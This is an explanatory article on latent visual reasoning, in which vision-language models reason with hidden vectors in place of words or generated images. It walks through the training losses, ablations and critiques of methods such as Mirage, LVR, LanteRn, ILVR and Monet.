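# Latent visual reasoning: multimodal models that think in hidden visual tokens instead of images

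## What are hidden visual tokens, and why use them?

A hidden, or latent, visual token is a vector (a list of numbers) that a vision-language model generates and feeds back to itself as a step of visual reasoning, without turning it into a word or a picture. Vision-language models are neural networks that take images and text as input and write text as output. When they reason step by step, they usually do so in sentences, and some systems also crop, draw or generate visible pictures. Since 2025, researchers have trained models to replace one of those sentences or pictures with a short sequence of vectors. They call this latent visual reasoning, where "latent" means that the step stays in the model's internal numbers.

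Hidden visual tokens are meant to give a model something like a mental picture, with a fraction of the computation needed to generate a real image. Several groups now doubt that the tokens hold anything like a picture, and that the model's answer depends on them.

### From patches to words

*Latent Visual Reasoning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) alters a standard design that has three parts. A vision encoder divides the image into a grid of patches and computes a vector for each. A projector converts those vectors into the form the language model uses to represent words. The language model then receives a single sequence containing the converted patch vectors, called visual embeddings, and the vectors for the words of the question.

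The language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that computes a vector, called the hidden state, at every position in the sequence. Each position draws on earlier ones through attention, a learned weighting of what came before. Normally, the model uses the final hidden state at the last position only to choose the next vocabulary entry. An output layer converts this hidden state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary, the model picks an entry, and the vector for that entry joins the sequence as the next input. This repeats until the answer is complete. *The Latent Space* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of hidden representations in language models, describes the process as a path from discrete symbols into continuous vectors and back to symbols.

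The image remains available throughout this process. Models keep hundreds or thousands of visual embeddings (*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, 2026), and every new word can attend to them. But little information returns from the top of the stack to the bottom. Although the final hidden state may have thousands of components, only the identity of the chosen word returns as input, and a choice among 131,072 words carries at most 17 bits. That figure somewhat overstates the loss, because later positions can still attend to the intermediate results of earlier ones, layer by layer. Still, the result of a full pass through the stack returns to the bottom only as a word, and latent visual reasoning allows more of it to return.

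### The latent loop

The model writes text until it produces a start marker, a special vocabulary entry that switches on latent generation. The transformer computes a hidden state at that position as usual, but the model skips the output layer and uses the hidden state itself as its next input. It repeats this for K steps. An end marker then stops the loop, and the model returns to writing text. The vectors between the two markers are called the latent block.

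Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space*, put the switch into a formula:

$$h_i = M(E(x);\, y_{<i})$$

$$y_i = \mathbb{1}[i \in I_L]\cdot \phi(h_i) \;+\; \mathbb{1}[i \notin I_L]\cdot E(\mathrm{Decode}(h_i))$$

Here $x$ is the question with its images, $E$ turns the input into vectors, $M$ is the model, $h_i$ is the hidden state at step $i$, and $y_i$ is the vector that the model takes as its next input. $I_L$ lists the steps that run in latent mode. $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in its brackets holds and 0 otherwise, so only one of the two terms applies at each step. In word mode, the model decodes $h_i$ into a word and looks up the vector for that word. In latent mode, it uses $h_i$ directly as the next input, or first passes it through an optional layer $\phi$.

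*Rethinking Latent Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) writes the sequence as the input $x$, the start marker, the latent visual tokens $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the end marker and then the answer. Each $z_t$ depends only on what precedes it, so it can draw on the image, the question and the earlier latent tokens, but not on the answer.

The loop is possible because hidden states and visual embeddings have the same number of components, but that does not make them interchangeable. Ordinary training shapes the final hidden state to predict the next word and does not prepare the bottom layer to receive it as an input. The proposals therefore all involve further training, and they differ largely in what they train the vectors to become. The number of steps, K, matters less to the basic idea. Developers usually fix it in advance, according to Li, Chen and colleagues.

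### One maze, three ways

A small planning problem shows the difference. *VSP*, by Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), is a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for spatial planning. One of its two scenarios shows a frozen lake from above as a square grid, from 3 by 3 up to 8 by 8, with the player, the goal and several holes at random positions. The model receives the picture and must list moves that bring the player to the goal without entering a hole. GPT-4o, the best model tested, solved 68% of the smallest maps and 23% of the largest with no special training. Those scores are now out of date, but the benchmark also tests seeing the map and reasoning over it separately, and the larger weakness was in seeing the map.

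Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used mazes of this type for training in *Machine Mental Imagery*, the paper that introduced the Mirage method. The answer to one of their worked examples is "right, down, down, down".

The text-only solution, which a larger model wrote as training material, takes more than two hundred words to cover those four moves. It begins with the hole directly below the player, which means the first step must go right. It then justifies each step down by the holes to the side and progress towards the goal. Anyone with the map can check each of these claims, but the text is vague in places where a glance at the map would settle the question. For example, the second move is justified partly on the grounds that the new column is "likely to lead towards" the goal, and the solution never includes a count of the squares.

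The same problem is easier when the model can read the route from a drawing. For each map, Yang and colleagues made a helper image, a copy of the map with a red arrow along a safe route from start to goal. When they supplied this image as an extra input, a fine-tuned model answered almost every problem correctly. But at test time the model has to make its own pictures. A drawing tool can only draw a route that the model has already worked out, so it helps more with tracking or checking a plan than with finding one. A model that generates images can instead render the lake after each move, as does MVoT, one of the systems that Yang and colleagues compared with Mirage. For this map, the model would generate four pictures for four moves, and each picture would become additional input to the next step.

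Mirage replaces the picture with a latent block, which has four vectors by default. The model is first trained to make these vectors approximate a compressed version of the red-arrow map. When it later answers a new question, there is no red-arrow map. The record contains any text that came before the block, the markers, and the list of moves.

In the worked example, the place for the helper image comes after all the written reasoning. The text has already listed all four moves by then, so it is hard to see how much a mental picture could add. Yang and colleagues also trained a version directly on the answers, without the written reasoning. That version illustrates the idea more clearly because the latent block is the only intermediate step.

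### Why not words, tools or pictures?

Researchers argue that words lose spatial detail. Yang and colleagues give the example of a jigsaw puzzle, where people picture how two fragments might align without first describing each edge in sentences. Li et al. (2026) make the same point in *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* about choosing which of several images most resembles a reference image, where a verbal description omits details and adds ambiguity.

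The maze is a poor case for this argument. To get written reasoning about individual moves on the lake, Yang and colleagues gave the writing model the map as rows of numbers, with 1 for the start, 0 for ice, −1 for a hole and 2 for the goal. A 3-by-3 lake with a hole in the middle becomes [[1,0,0],[0,−1,0],[0,0,2]], which is all a planner needs. If a model fails on the picture of that lake, it has more likely misidentified a square than lacked the words to describe the map, which fits what Wu and colleagues found. The jigsaw is a better case because no short description captures the contour and shading along a torn edge.

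Li, Sun and colleagues also worry that as written reasoning grows longer, the text comes to dominate the context and overshadows the image. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* gives some support to the claim that text comes to dominate. It reports that attention to the image peaks in the first steps of generation and then drops quickly, as attention moves to the reasoning already written. But it also found that deleting visual tokens partway through generation affected the answers much less than one might expect. On video benchmarks, the models could lose up to 65% of the input tokens during generation with no effect on performance. So by the time attention to the image fades, the model may already have taken what it needed from it, in which case a later visual step would contribute less.

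Tools have a different limitation. Researchers often call the use of visible intermediate images "thinking with images". In many such systems, the model calls external software to crop or zoom the image or draw an auxiliary line, and the encoder then processes the edited image. Li, Sun and colleagues object that the model can then do only what the tool's designers provided for, and that changing the set of tools often requires substantial retraining. They also point out that models frequently don't use the new sub-image, because of biases in their training data. A zoom tool would do little for the frozen lake, since the whole map already fits in view. A vector that the model computes for itself is not limited to a fixed set of operations, at least in principle.

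The remaining option is for the model to generate its own images. Yang and colleagues object to the computation this takes, in training as well as in drawing, because a model needs extensive pre-training before it can generate images. They also argue that a single model that learns both to synthesise pixels and to reason logically often reasons worse, because the two tasks make such different demands. Li, Sun and colleagues are also unsure whether visual information survives being drawn and then encoded again. A latent block avoids both steps because its vectors stay in the format the language model works in.

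These three reasons for trying the method would hold even if the vectors contained no useful information, so they don't show that a hidden state will carry the missing contour or route.

### The comparison with mental imagery

The word "imagery" in the title of the Mirage paper refers to psychological research. Yang and colleagues cite Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler's 1971 study of mental rotation and Stephen Kosslyn's later work, from which they take the idea that people reason with simplified sketches that keep only what the task requires. Mirage uses four vectors instead of a full picture, and these are meant to serve as the sketch.

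The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagery and Imagination* describes experiments of the Shepard and Metzler type, in which participants saw two figures in different orientations and judged whether they were the same. People took longer the further the second figure was rotated, which suggests that they were rotating an image in their minds. Experiments on mental scanning gave a similar result. The encyclopedia entry *Imagery, Mental* reports that after people studied a map, the time they took to reach an item increased linearly with its distance from the point where they had been focusing.

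Researchers have disagreed for decades about what these results imply about the format of mental images. Kosslyn held that mental images represent things roughly as pictures do. Zenon Pylyshyn and Daniel Dennett held that the underlying representation works more like a description, whatever the experience feels like. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with a box that displays a rabbit. The box might contain a slide projector or a computer processing binary code, and a viewer couldn't tell which from the display alone. Success at a task is no better evidence of the format. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people with aphantasia, who have little or no mental imagery, perform quite typically on mental rotation tasks.

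If good performance does not establish imagery in people, it cannot establish it in a network. The analogy is also looser than the vocabulary suggests. In people, mental rotation takes longer as the angle grows. A latent block whose length the developers fixed in advance cannot show a similar effect, because the model spends the same four steps on an easy lake as on a hard one. Psychology inspired the method but offers no evidence that the models work this way.

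### From Mirage to late 2026

*Beyond the Eye* (2026) traces latent visual reasoning back to Coconut, a 2024 method that feeds hidden states back into the model during text-only reasoning. It lists AURORA, which gave a multimodal model dedicated perception tokens, as one of the early steps towards images. Li, Chen and colleagues credit Mirage (June 2025) with introducing latent visual reasoning.

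In September 2025, Li, Sun and colleagues at the University of California, Davis and the chip maker AMD followed with LVR, a name many later papers use for the whole field. LVR uses no helper images and has the vectors reconstruct the part of the original image that matters for the question. Later, Monet took its training targets from a teacher model, while *Latent Implicit Visual Reasoning* gave the vectors no explicit target. Ray et al. (2026), in *Mull-Tokens*, proposed tokens that can hold visual or textual information as needed, partly because they had found that mixing written thoughts with purely visual vectors could do worse on a visual puzzle than text alone.

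In 2026, Li, Chen and colleagues argued that current models hardly use the vectors, and Zhu, Wang and colleagues reported in *Leveraging Latent Visual Reasoning in Silence* that replacing them with random noise reduces accuracy only slightly.

In the autumn of 2026, some groups applied the method to new problems and others tried to repair it. *Skip the Talk, Re-Focus on Vision* (2026) applies it to segmentation, in which a model must mark the exact pixels of the object a question refers to. *Latent Visual Contrastive Reasoning with Multi-Branch Exploration* (2026) has the model form several latent branches, each a competing hypothesis about what matters in the image. Xiao and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, trained the vectors to stay closer to the relevant visual evidence in models of up to 235 billion parameters. They believe theirs is the first demonstration at that scale. Most of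 the earlier results come from far smaller models. Mirage and LVR built on the Qwen2.5-VL family, and Mirage's main experiments used a 7-billion-parameter version.

The work described here is all research. As of early October 2026, no laboratory appears to have disclosed using latent visual tokens in a deployed product, but companies publish so little about the internals of their models that this is weak evidence of whether any product uses them. The most similar technique in the news is "recurrent depth", also known as looped transformers. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI had used it in part of its Astra model. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) adds that OpenAI disputes a report that a new technique may have made the model's thoughts less transparent. A looped transformer sends a hidden state through some of the same layers several times before the model emits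 its next token. As the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out, this adds hidden computation but does not by itself suppress the visible reasoning. A latent visual token instead takes up its own position in the sequence, where a word or an image would otherwise have been.

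## How does a model learn to imitate a helper image?

The first methods for training latent visual tokens teach the model to copy the vectors that the vision encoder computes from a helper image, which the model will not have at test time. Mirage, LVR and two later systems, LanteRn and ILVR, all do this, but they start from different images and keep different amounts of information from them.

### Making the training examples

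Few datasets contain the picture a person might imagine halfway through a problem, so Yang and colleagues made helper images for Mirage, using a different method for each task. For the frozen lake, the helper image was the map with the red arrow. In a second maze task, the model must predict the outcome of a list of moves, and the helper image shows the player's position after some of them. For jigsaw puzzles, they pasted one of the two candidate pieces, picked at random, into the gap, where even the wrong piece helps because the mismatch is visible.

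Helper images were harder to make for questions about a change of viewpoint. To show what someone would see after turning left, for example, Yang and colleagues generated a video with a model, took nine frames from it and had a vision-language model choose the most informative. They acknowledge that these frames can add noise, because there is no true image to check them against.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the larger model that wrote the reasoning, was given the question, the correct answer and the helper image, and marked where the image belonged in its text. For the maze, it was told to pretend that it had worked out the moves itself and never to mention the second image. The image comes after the reasoning for the lake, but in the published examples it comes before the reasoning for the viewpoint question and between two sentences for the jigsaw.

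The model that wrote all this text already had the answer and was justifying it, which may be why the maze reasoning described earlier is so vague. Yang and colleagues accept that the quality of this text limits what Mirage can learn. When they fine-tuned an ordinary model to plan routes, it reached 47% accuracy with written reasoning and 72% with bare answers. Mirage also did worse with written reasoning, at 58% compared with 76%. They suggest that flaws in the reasoning are partly responsible, and that tasks which depend heavily on perception may gain little from written reasoning.

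The training sets are small. For route planning, Yang and colleagues used 1,000 maps, including 400 of the largest size (6 by 6), with three versions of the reasoning for each map.

### Reducing a picture to four vectors

Let $e_1, \dots, e_n$ be the patch vectors of the helper image. Reproducing all of them would take a very long latent block, so Yang and colleagues use average pooling, which replaces a group of vectors with their mean. If $G_j$ is the $j$-th group of patches and $|G_j|$ is the number of patches in it, the target is

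$$z^*_j = \frac{1}{|G_j|}\sum_{i \in G_j} e_i, \qquad j = 1, \dots, K.$$

With K = 4, the whole red-arrow map becomes four vectors. Researchers call these targets oracle latents because they come from the true helper image.

A toy example shows what averaging does. Suppose that a helper image has four patches, two by two, and that each patch vector has two components. The first component responds to ice and the second to the red arrow (real embeddings have far more components, without such tidy meanings). The arrow runs along the top row, so both top patches are (2, 2) and both bottom patches are (4, 0). With K = 1, the target is

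$$z^* = \frac{(2,2)+(2,2)+(4,0)+(4,0)}{4} = (3,1).$$

An arrow down the left-hand column would give the same four vectors in a different order, so their average would be the same. The target would show that the map has a route on it, but not which route. Real targets lose less information because four means describe more than one does, and because a vision encoder mixes some information about position and surroundings into every patch vector. Still, averaging tends to blur details such as a route through a 6-by-6 maze.

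The model's training then needs a loss, a number that grows as its output gets worse. Mirage compares the directions of the predicted vector $\hat z$ and the target $z^*$. The usual form of this cosine loss is

$$\ell_{\cos}(\hat z, z^*) = 1 - \frac{\hat z \cdot z^*}{\lVert \hat z\rVert\,\lVert z^*\rVert},$$

where the dot is the sum of the products of matching components and the double bars denote a vector's length. The loss is 0 when the two vectors point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. For the target (3, 1), a good prediction might be (2, 1):

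$$1 - \frac{2\cdot 3 + 1\cdot 1}{\sqrt{5}\,\sqrt{10}} \approx 1 - 0.99 = 0.01.$$

A poor one might be (0, 2), which has plenty of arrow and no ice:

$$1 - \frac{0\cdot 3 + 2\cdot 1}{2\,\sqrt{10}} \approx 1 - 0.32 = 0.68.$$

The cosine loss ignores length, so the prediction (6, 2) would have a loss of exactly 0 even though it is twice as long as the target.

### Stage one: copying the targets

The first stage of training teaches the model to write the text and to produce the vectors at the same time. In simplified notation, the full loss is

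$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \sum_{j=1}^{K} \ell_{\cos}(\hat z_j, z^*_j) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(z^*), \qquad \hat z_j = h_\theta(x, o_{\text{pre}}, z^*_{<j}),$$

with the text loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(v) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(o_{\text{pre},i} \mid x, o_{\text{pre},<i}) - \sum_i \log p_\theta(o_{\text{post},i} \mid x, o_{\text{pre}}, v, o_{\text{post},<i}).$$

Here $x$ is the question with its images, $o_{\text{pre}}$ is the text before the helper image, and $o_{\text{post}}$ is the text after it, including the answer. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. $h_\theta$ is the final hidden state, which serves as the predicted vector $\hat z_j$. $p_\theta$ is the model's probability for the correct next word, and the subscripts $<i$ and $<j$ mean everything before that position. $v$ stands for the latent vectors between the two pieces of text,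 and $\gamma$ sets the weight of the text loss. Each term of the text loss shrinks as the probability of the correct word rises, from 2.3 at a probability of 0.1 to about 0.1 at a probability of 0.9.

In stage one, $v$ is the set of true targets $z^*$. This is teacher forcing, in which the model receives the correct earlier steps instead of its own outputs. The model receives the true first vector before it predicts the second, and all K true vectors before it writes the rest of the text.

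For the maze, those true vectors come from a map with the answer drawn on it. In the version of Mirage without written reasoning, the model can therefore reduce its text loss by learning to read a route from the vectors. Only the visual loss trains it to work out the route, since it has to predict the first vector before seeing any of them. At test time it has to do both, and the vectors it reads are worse than any it saw in training.

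The paper describes $\gamma$, which sets the balance between the text and visual losses, inconsistently. In the formula, $\gamma$ multiplies the text loss, and the main text sets it to 0.1, which makes the visual loss ten times as heavy. The appendix describes $\gamma$ as the weight of the visual loss, also with a value of 0.1, but its table of settings lists the value as 10. For anyone reproducing this stage, either loss could therefore be ten times as heavy as the other. A smaller inconsistency is that the diagram of the method labels the visual loss L2, a measure of distance, while the text and formula specify cosine similarity.

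### Stage two: dropping the picture

The second stage removes the visual loss and the true vectors:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}(z), \qquad z_j = h_\theta(x, o_{\text{pre}}, z_{<j}).$$

The model now generates each $z_j$ from its own earlier vectors and is trained only to predict the text. Yang and colleagues drop the visual loss because it over-constrains the model, penalising every departure from the pooled picture, including any that would make the answer easier to find. In the toy example, a vector that recorded which patches the arrow crosses could be more useful than (3, 1) and still have a higher loss.

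If the vectors no longer have a target, the model has to learn what to put in them from the text that follows. This works because the vectors are continuous. Suppose the correct first move is "right", but the model gives "down" a higher probability. The training procedure can calculate how a tiny change in each component of the fourth vector would alter the probability of "right". It can then calculate how tiny changes in the parameters would alter that vector, and work back through the third, second and first vectors in the same way. The result is the gradient, which it uses to adjust each parameter. A written word would break this chain of calculations, because a tiny change in the hidden state usually doesn't change which word is chosen.

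Stage two is slower to train than stage one. On the second maze task, it took 7.2 hours on one GPU, compared with 3.5 hours for stage one with the same settings. This is probably because the model must generate its latent tokens one after another, whereas teacher forcing lets it process all the positions together.

$\mathcal{L}_2$ does not force the latent vectors to stay similar to image embeddings. To see whether they drift, Yang and colleagues used t-SNE to plot the latent tokens from 100 examples alongside text and image embeddings. The latent tokens formed a compact cluster just outside the image embeddings and clearly apart from the text. This suggests that they did not become word-like, though t-SNE flattens high-dimensional data into two dimensions and often distorts the distances between clusters. The plots also cannot show whether the tokens still encode a route.

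### What each stage adds

Yang and colleagues trained versions of Mirage with one stage removed, and in the conference version of the paper they also tried a cruder way of making the targets. These are the results for route planning on the lake, using the training data with written reasoning:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning only, no latent tokens | 47% |
| Stage one only | 21% |
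| Stage two only | 52% |
| Both stages, random pooling | 52% |
| Both stages, average pooling | 58% |

After stage one alone, the model is less than half as accurate as one trained only on text. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the constraint on the vectors. Teacher forcing could also explain it, because the model continues from true vectors in training but from its own at inference. Stage two removes both the constraint and the teacher forcing, so comparing results with and without it doesn't show which caused the drop. A useful test would be to keep the visual loss but feed the model its own vectors during training.

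Stage two alone, without helper images, gains five of the eleven points that separate text-only training from full Mirage. Helper images account for at most the other six. Those six seem to depend on good targets, because a model that first copied randomly pooled vectors finished no better than one that skipped the copying. Yang and colleagues conclude that both stages are necessary, which is a little strong for the evidence. With 400 test maps, the difference between 52% and 58% has a standard error of about 3.5 points if the two results are treated as independent, and the paper reports a single random seed.

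The version published at CVPR 2026, a computer-vision conference, keeps the method and these main results from the June 2025 preprint. It adds the random-pooling test, an experiment with two helper images and comparisons with more rival systems. It omits a weak result from the preprint, in which a 3-billion-parameter model scored 68% on geometry with Mirage and 67% when trained on bare answers. Both versions contain the confusion over $\gamma$.

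### Copying part of the original image

Helper images take effort to make, and every new kind of problem needs its own recipe. Li, Sun and colleagues avoid the problem in LVR by taking the targets from the image in the question. They train on Visual CoT, a dataset of 438,000 questions about images in which a box marks the region needed for the answer. The encoder processes the whole image as usual, and the training program picks out the embeddings of the patches inside the box. These become the targets $v_1, \dots, v_T$, one for each patch, in the order in which they appear in the input. The visual loss is the mean squared error

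$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LVR}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert h_t - v_t\rVert^2,$$

where $h_t$ is the model's final hidden state at the $t$-th latent position. Li, Sun and colleagues multiply this by a weight and add it to the usual text loss.

Squared error measures distance, so unlike the cosine loss, it also penalizes errors in a vector's length. With the toy target (3, 1), the predictions (0, 2) and (6, 2) both have a squared error of 10. Their cosine losses are 0.68 and 0.

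LVR's targets lose no information to averaging. They also keep some context, because the encoder computed each one using the rest of the image. But the same vectors are already in the model's input, and the model can attend to them directly when it answers. A perfect reconstruction would only copy them to a position closer to the answer, which might help the model concentrate on the right region but adds no information. LVR also cannot use anything missing from the input as a target. In the frozen lake task, the input has no red arrow to copy, and the relevant region is the whole map.

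The other drawback is that the model may have to produce many embeddings. The image sizes that Li, Sun and colleagues allow imply one embedding for each square of 28 by 28 pixels, so even a modest region of 280 by 140 pixels has 50 targets. Since the number varies between questions, the model should ideally learn when to stop. Li, Sun and colleagues tried two ways of teaching it. In one, an extra loss trained the model to predict the end marker at the right moment, but the model learned to skip the latent block. In the other, generation stopped once the hidden state came close to a learned "end" vector, but often it never did. Accuracy on V*, a benchmark for finding small details in images, fell from about 82% to 40%.

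They settled on a fixed number of steps at test time, either 4, 8 or 16. In eight steps, a model that followed its training order through the 50-patch region above would cover only most of the top row. Yet the 7-billion-parameter model scored between 80.6% and 81.7% on V* with all three settings. If the answer depended on reconstructing the full region, more steps would probably help.

Li, Sun and colleagues also tested whether the hidden state needs a translation layer (the optional $\phi$ in the latent loop formula) before it can match a visual embedding. Both layer designs they tried lowered the V* score, to 74.4% and 79.6%. The researchers take this to mean that the language model already represents images and words in a common space.

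Li, Sun and colleagues call LVR's supervised stage "teacher forcing" because the box determines what the model must reconstruct. The term usually means giving the model the true vectors as input, and *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), a study of four such systems, states that LVR does this too. The study also states that LVR averages its targets into a fixed number of vectors, but the LVR paper describes no such averaging, and its loss has one target per patch.

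### Encoding the crop separately

*LanteRn* (Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, combines the boxes of Visual CoT with Mirage's average pooling. For each question, a very large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, wrote a plan (such as finding a game's title on a screen), chose the relevant boxes and drew a conclusion from their contents. In the training text, a latent block replaces each box, and the model being trained never sees the coordinates. The targets are K pooled vectors, and the visual loss is again the mean squared error.

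LanteRn differs from LVR mainly in cropping the region first and encoding the crop as a separate image. If a question concerns a cup on a crowded table, LVR's embeddings of the cup may include information about the plate beside it and the cup's place in the scene. A separate crop removes that context, which makes it harder to tell whether the cup is to the left of the plate. But separate encoding works with any image, including one that isn't part of the original, so LanteRn's method could use a red-arrow map as its target, unlike LVR's.

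An experiment in the later study by Viveiros and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much information averaging loses. They hid the relevant region of each input image during training and testing, so the model could get its contents only from the latent tokens. With oracle latents, the model scored 75%. A model that also saw the full image scored 79%, and one trained with empty placeholders and a hidden region scored 59%. The averaged vectors therefore recovered most of what the hidden region had contributed, and the researchers attribute the remaining gap to compression. The result is reassuring for questions about what a region contains, but it is weaker evidence about mazes, where the answer depends on the connections between many small parts.

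The experiment had to hide the region because an ordinary crop repeats what the input already shows. LanteRn and LVR both have this weakness. Mirage's red-arrow map is a better target in this respect because drawing it requires solving the maze.

### Several blocks and a slowly changing teacher

A single average has to serve the whole solution, even if different steps need different details. *Interleaved Latent Visual Reasoning with Selective Perceptual Modeling* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with ILVR, which alternates text with several latent blocks and can use a new helper image for each step. A second copy of the model, the teacher, chooses the targets. At step $i$, the teacher receives the question, the reasoning so far and the helper image $I_i$. It forms a query vector from the question and the reasoning, then uses it to select the K features of the helper image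 that matter most at that step. The model in training, the student, learns to match these features.

The teacher is a smoothed version of the student. After each training update, its parameters move a small part of the way towards the student's:

$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} \leftarrow m\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + (1-m)\,\theta_{\text{student}},$$

where $m$ is slightly below 1. With $m$ = 0.99, for example, the teacher would move 1% of the distance each time. If the student chose its own targets, they would shift with every update and the student would be chasing them. The slow average keeps them steadier while still letting them improve.

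Selecting patches preserves detail that averaging loses. In the toy example, the teacher could select the top-left patch to locate the start of the route and pass on (2, 2) unchanged, whereas the mean (3, 1) matches none of the four patches. But selection discards everything in the patches it leaves out. The method therefore depends on how well the teacher selects patches, and early in training the teacher is a copy of a model that has barely begun to learn the task.

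An experiment in the conference version of Mirage gives some support to the idea of several visual steps. Adding a second helper image raised a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 68% to 75% on the task of predicting how a list of moves ends. Yang and colleagues also noticed that models trained with one helper image sometimes produced several latent blocks on multi-step problems, although they had not been trained to.

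### How many vectors?

In Mirage, lengthening the block of latent tokens improves accuracy very little and then reduces it, even though a longer block can hold more of the picture. On the same move-prediction task, Yang and colleagues report 86% accuracy with two latent tokens, 87% with four and 88% with six. (Their scores for the separate map sizes imply 88% with two tokens as well.) With eight, accuracy falls to 75%, well below the 84% of a model trained on written reasoning without latent tokens.

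LanteRn's accuracy neither collapsed nor steadily improved with more latent tokens. Viveiros and colleagues trained versions with 4, 8, 16 and 32 latent tokens, and a text-only version on the same data. After supervised training, all five scored between 79% and 81% on held-out Visual CoT questions. The latent versions were better at locating objects, scoring 49% to 53% against 45% for the text-only version. At judging the relative position of objects, the 4-token version matched the text-only version at 72%, while the 8-, 16- and 32-token versions scored 68%, 55% and 66%.

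Yang and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate because each vector builds on earlier ones, so a small mistake at the start can make later vectors increasingly inaccurate. Viveiros and colleagues tested this on LVR. They gave the model the true vectors for the first few positions, let it continue alone, and measured the cosine similarity between each predicted vector and its target. When the model received no true vectors, similarity fell from 0.48 at the first position to 0.43 at the seventh. When it received the first six, similarity at the seventh was 0.48.

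Errors accumulate in LVR, but they explain only a small part of the shortfall. Even with a perfect start, the predicted vectors were only about half aligned with the embeddings the model had trained to reproduce, although those embeddings were in its input.

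## Can the tokens be trained without copying an image?

Latent visual tokens can help a model without imitating the embeddings of a picture. But adding blank positions to the input and training the model on correct answers does not seem to be enough. Two groups tried this as a control and found no gain over ordinary fine-tuning. The more successful designs train the model in a way that gets visual information into the tokens, for example by using a teacher model that sees the helper image, or by temporarily blocking every other route from the image to the answer.

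### Copying the effect of a picture

In *Monet*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) object that averaging a helper image distorts its details. They also consider the text loss a weak training signal, because a model can memorise the words that follow a latent block without using the block. Their method therefore trains the latent vectors to have the same effect on the model as the helper image, whether or not they resemble it.

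The training data are worked solutions with helper images between the sentences. To make sure the images matter, Wang and colleagues kept only questions that Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered wrongly from the original image and that the 72-billion-parameter version answered correctly from the helper images alone. About 125,000 examples passed. Two other language models then marked the words in each solution that describe something visible in a helper image. One task is to remove all the pyramids from a scene, then everything blue, then everything red, and count the orange objects that remain. A helper image shows the scene without the pyramids, and the marked words after it include "five" and "red cube". Few helper images show a new state like this, because about 95% of the examples come from Visual CoT, where the helper image is a crop or a copy with a box drawn on it.

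Supervised training has three stages:

1. The model learns to write the solutions with the helper images in view. Before this warm-up it made little use of them, and seeing a helper image barely improved its predictions of the marked words. The benefit grew as training went on.
2. Two copies of the warmed-up model read each solution. The teacher, whose parameters stay fixed, sees the helper images as usual. The student generates a latent block after each helper image, and an attention mask hides the image from all the later words. Only the latent tokens can see it, so whatever those words gain from the picture has to pass through the tokens. Training pushes the student's hidden states at the marked words towards the teacher's.
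3. The student's latent vectors become the new targets. Training starts again from the warmed-up model, this time with no helper images, and the model learns to generate those vectors from the question and the preceding text.

The matching loss in stage two, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}$, is the cosine loss between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at each marked word, summed over all layers. Stage three applies the same loss to the latent tokens. In both stages, Wang and colleagues multiply the matching loss by two and add it to the ordinary text loss. They then refine the model with reinforcement learning adapted to latent tokens.

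Monet still ends with imitation, but the vectors it imitates have already served as substitutes for a picture. As with Mirage, the model that produced the targets could see the helper image, and the final model cannot. The missing information is still in the input if the helper image is a crop, but the model has to work out the change if the image shows a scene with the pyramids removed.

### Why the gradient passes only through the latent tokens

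In stage two, the student could match the teacher without making its latent tokens useful. Both models receive the same correct words during training, so at "red cube" the student could come close to the teacher's hidden state from the text alone. It could then get closer by changing how it processes text, without storing any information in the latent vectors.

Let $z$ stand for the latent vectors and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. A change in $\theta$ can affect the matching loss by two routes:

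$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}}{d\theta} = \underbrace{\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial \theta}}_{\text{through the latent tokens}} + \underbrace{\left.\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{obs}}}{\partial \theta}\right|_{z\text{ fixed}}}_{\text{every other route}}$$

Monet keeps the part that passes through the latent tokens and discards the rest.

Suppose the teacher's state at a word is the number 3 and the student's is $z + b$, where $z$ comes from the latent token and $b$ from the surrounding text. Both $z$ and $b$ start at 0. Unrestricted training could remove the error by raising $b$ to 3 and leaving $z$ at 0, so the latent token would learn nothing. With the restriction, the loss can fall only if $z$ rises. In the real network, the same parameters produce $z$ and $b$, so $b$ changes too, but only as a side effect. The restriction applies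 only to the matching loss, and the text loss still trains the model through every path.

Removing the restriction lowered Monet's score after supervised training from 82.2% to 46.1% on V*, the benchmark for small details. The lower score is 30 points below that of the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Since stage three starts again from the warmed-up model, the harm presumably came from the target vectors that the unrestricted stage two produced. However, the unrestricted version did better on VisualPuzzles, a set of abstract puzzles unlike the training data, scoring 33.7% against 30.5%.

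Other parts of stage two also matter on V*. The score fell to 75.4% without the matching loss and to 73.3% when the latent tokens could not see the helper images. But ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, without latent tokens, reached 81.7%, only one question short of the full supervised method on V*'s 191 questions. The V* ablations therefore show that badly trained latent tokens lower the score, but not that well-trained ones raise it much. The full method had a larger lead on HRBench8K, which uses very large images, scoring 66.0% against 61.6% for ordinary fine-tuning.

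### Training on the answers alone

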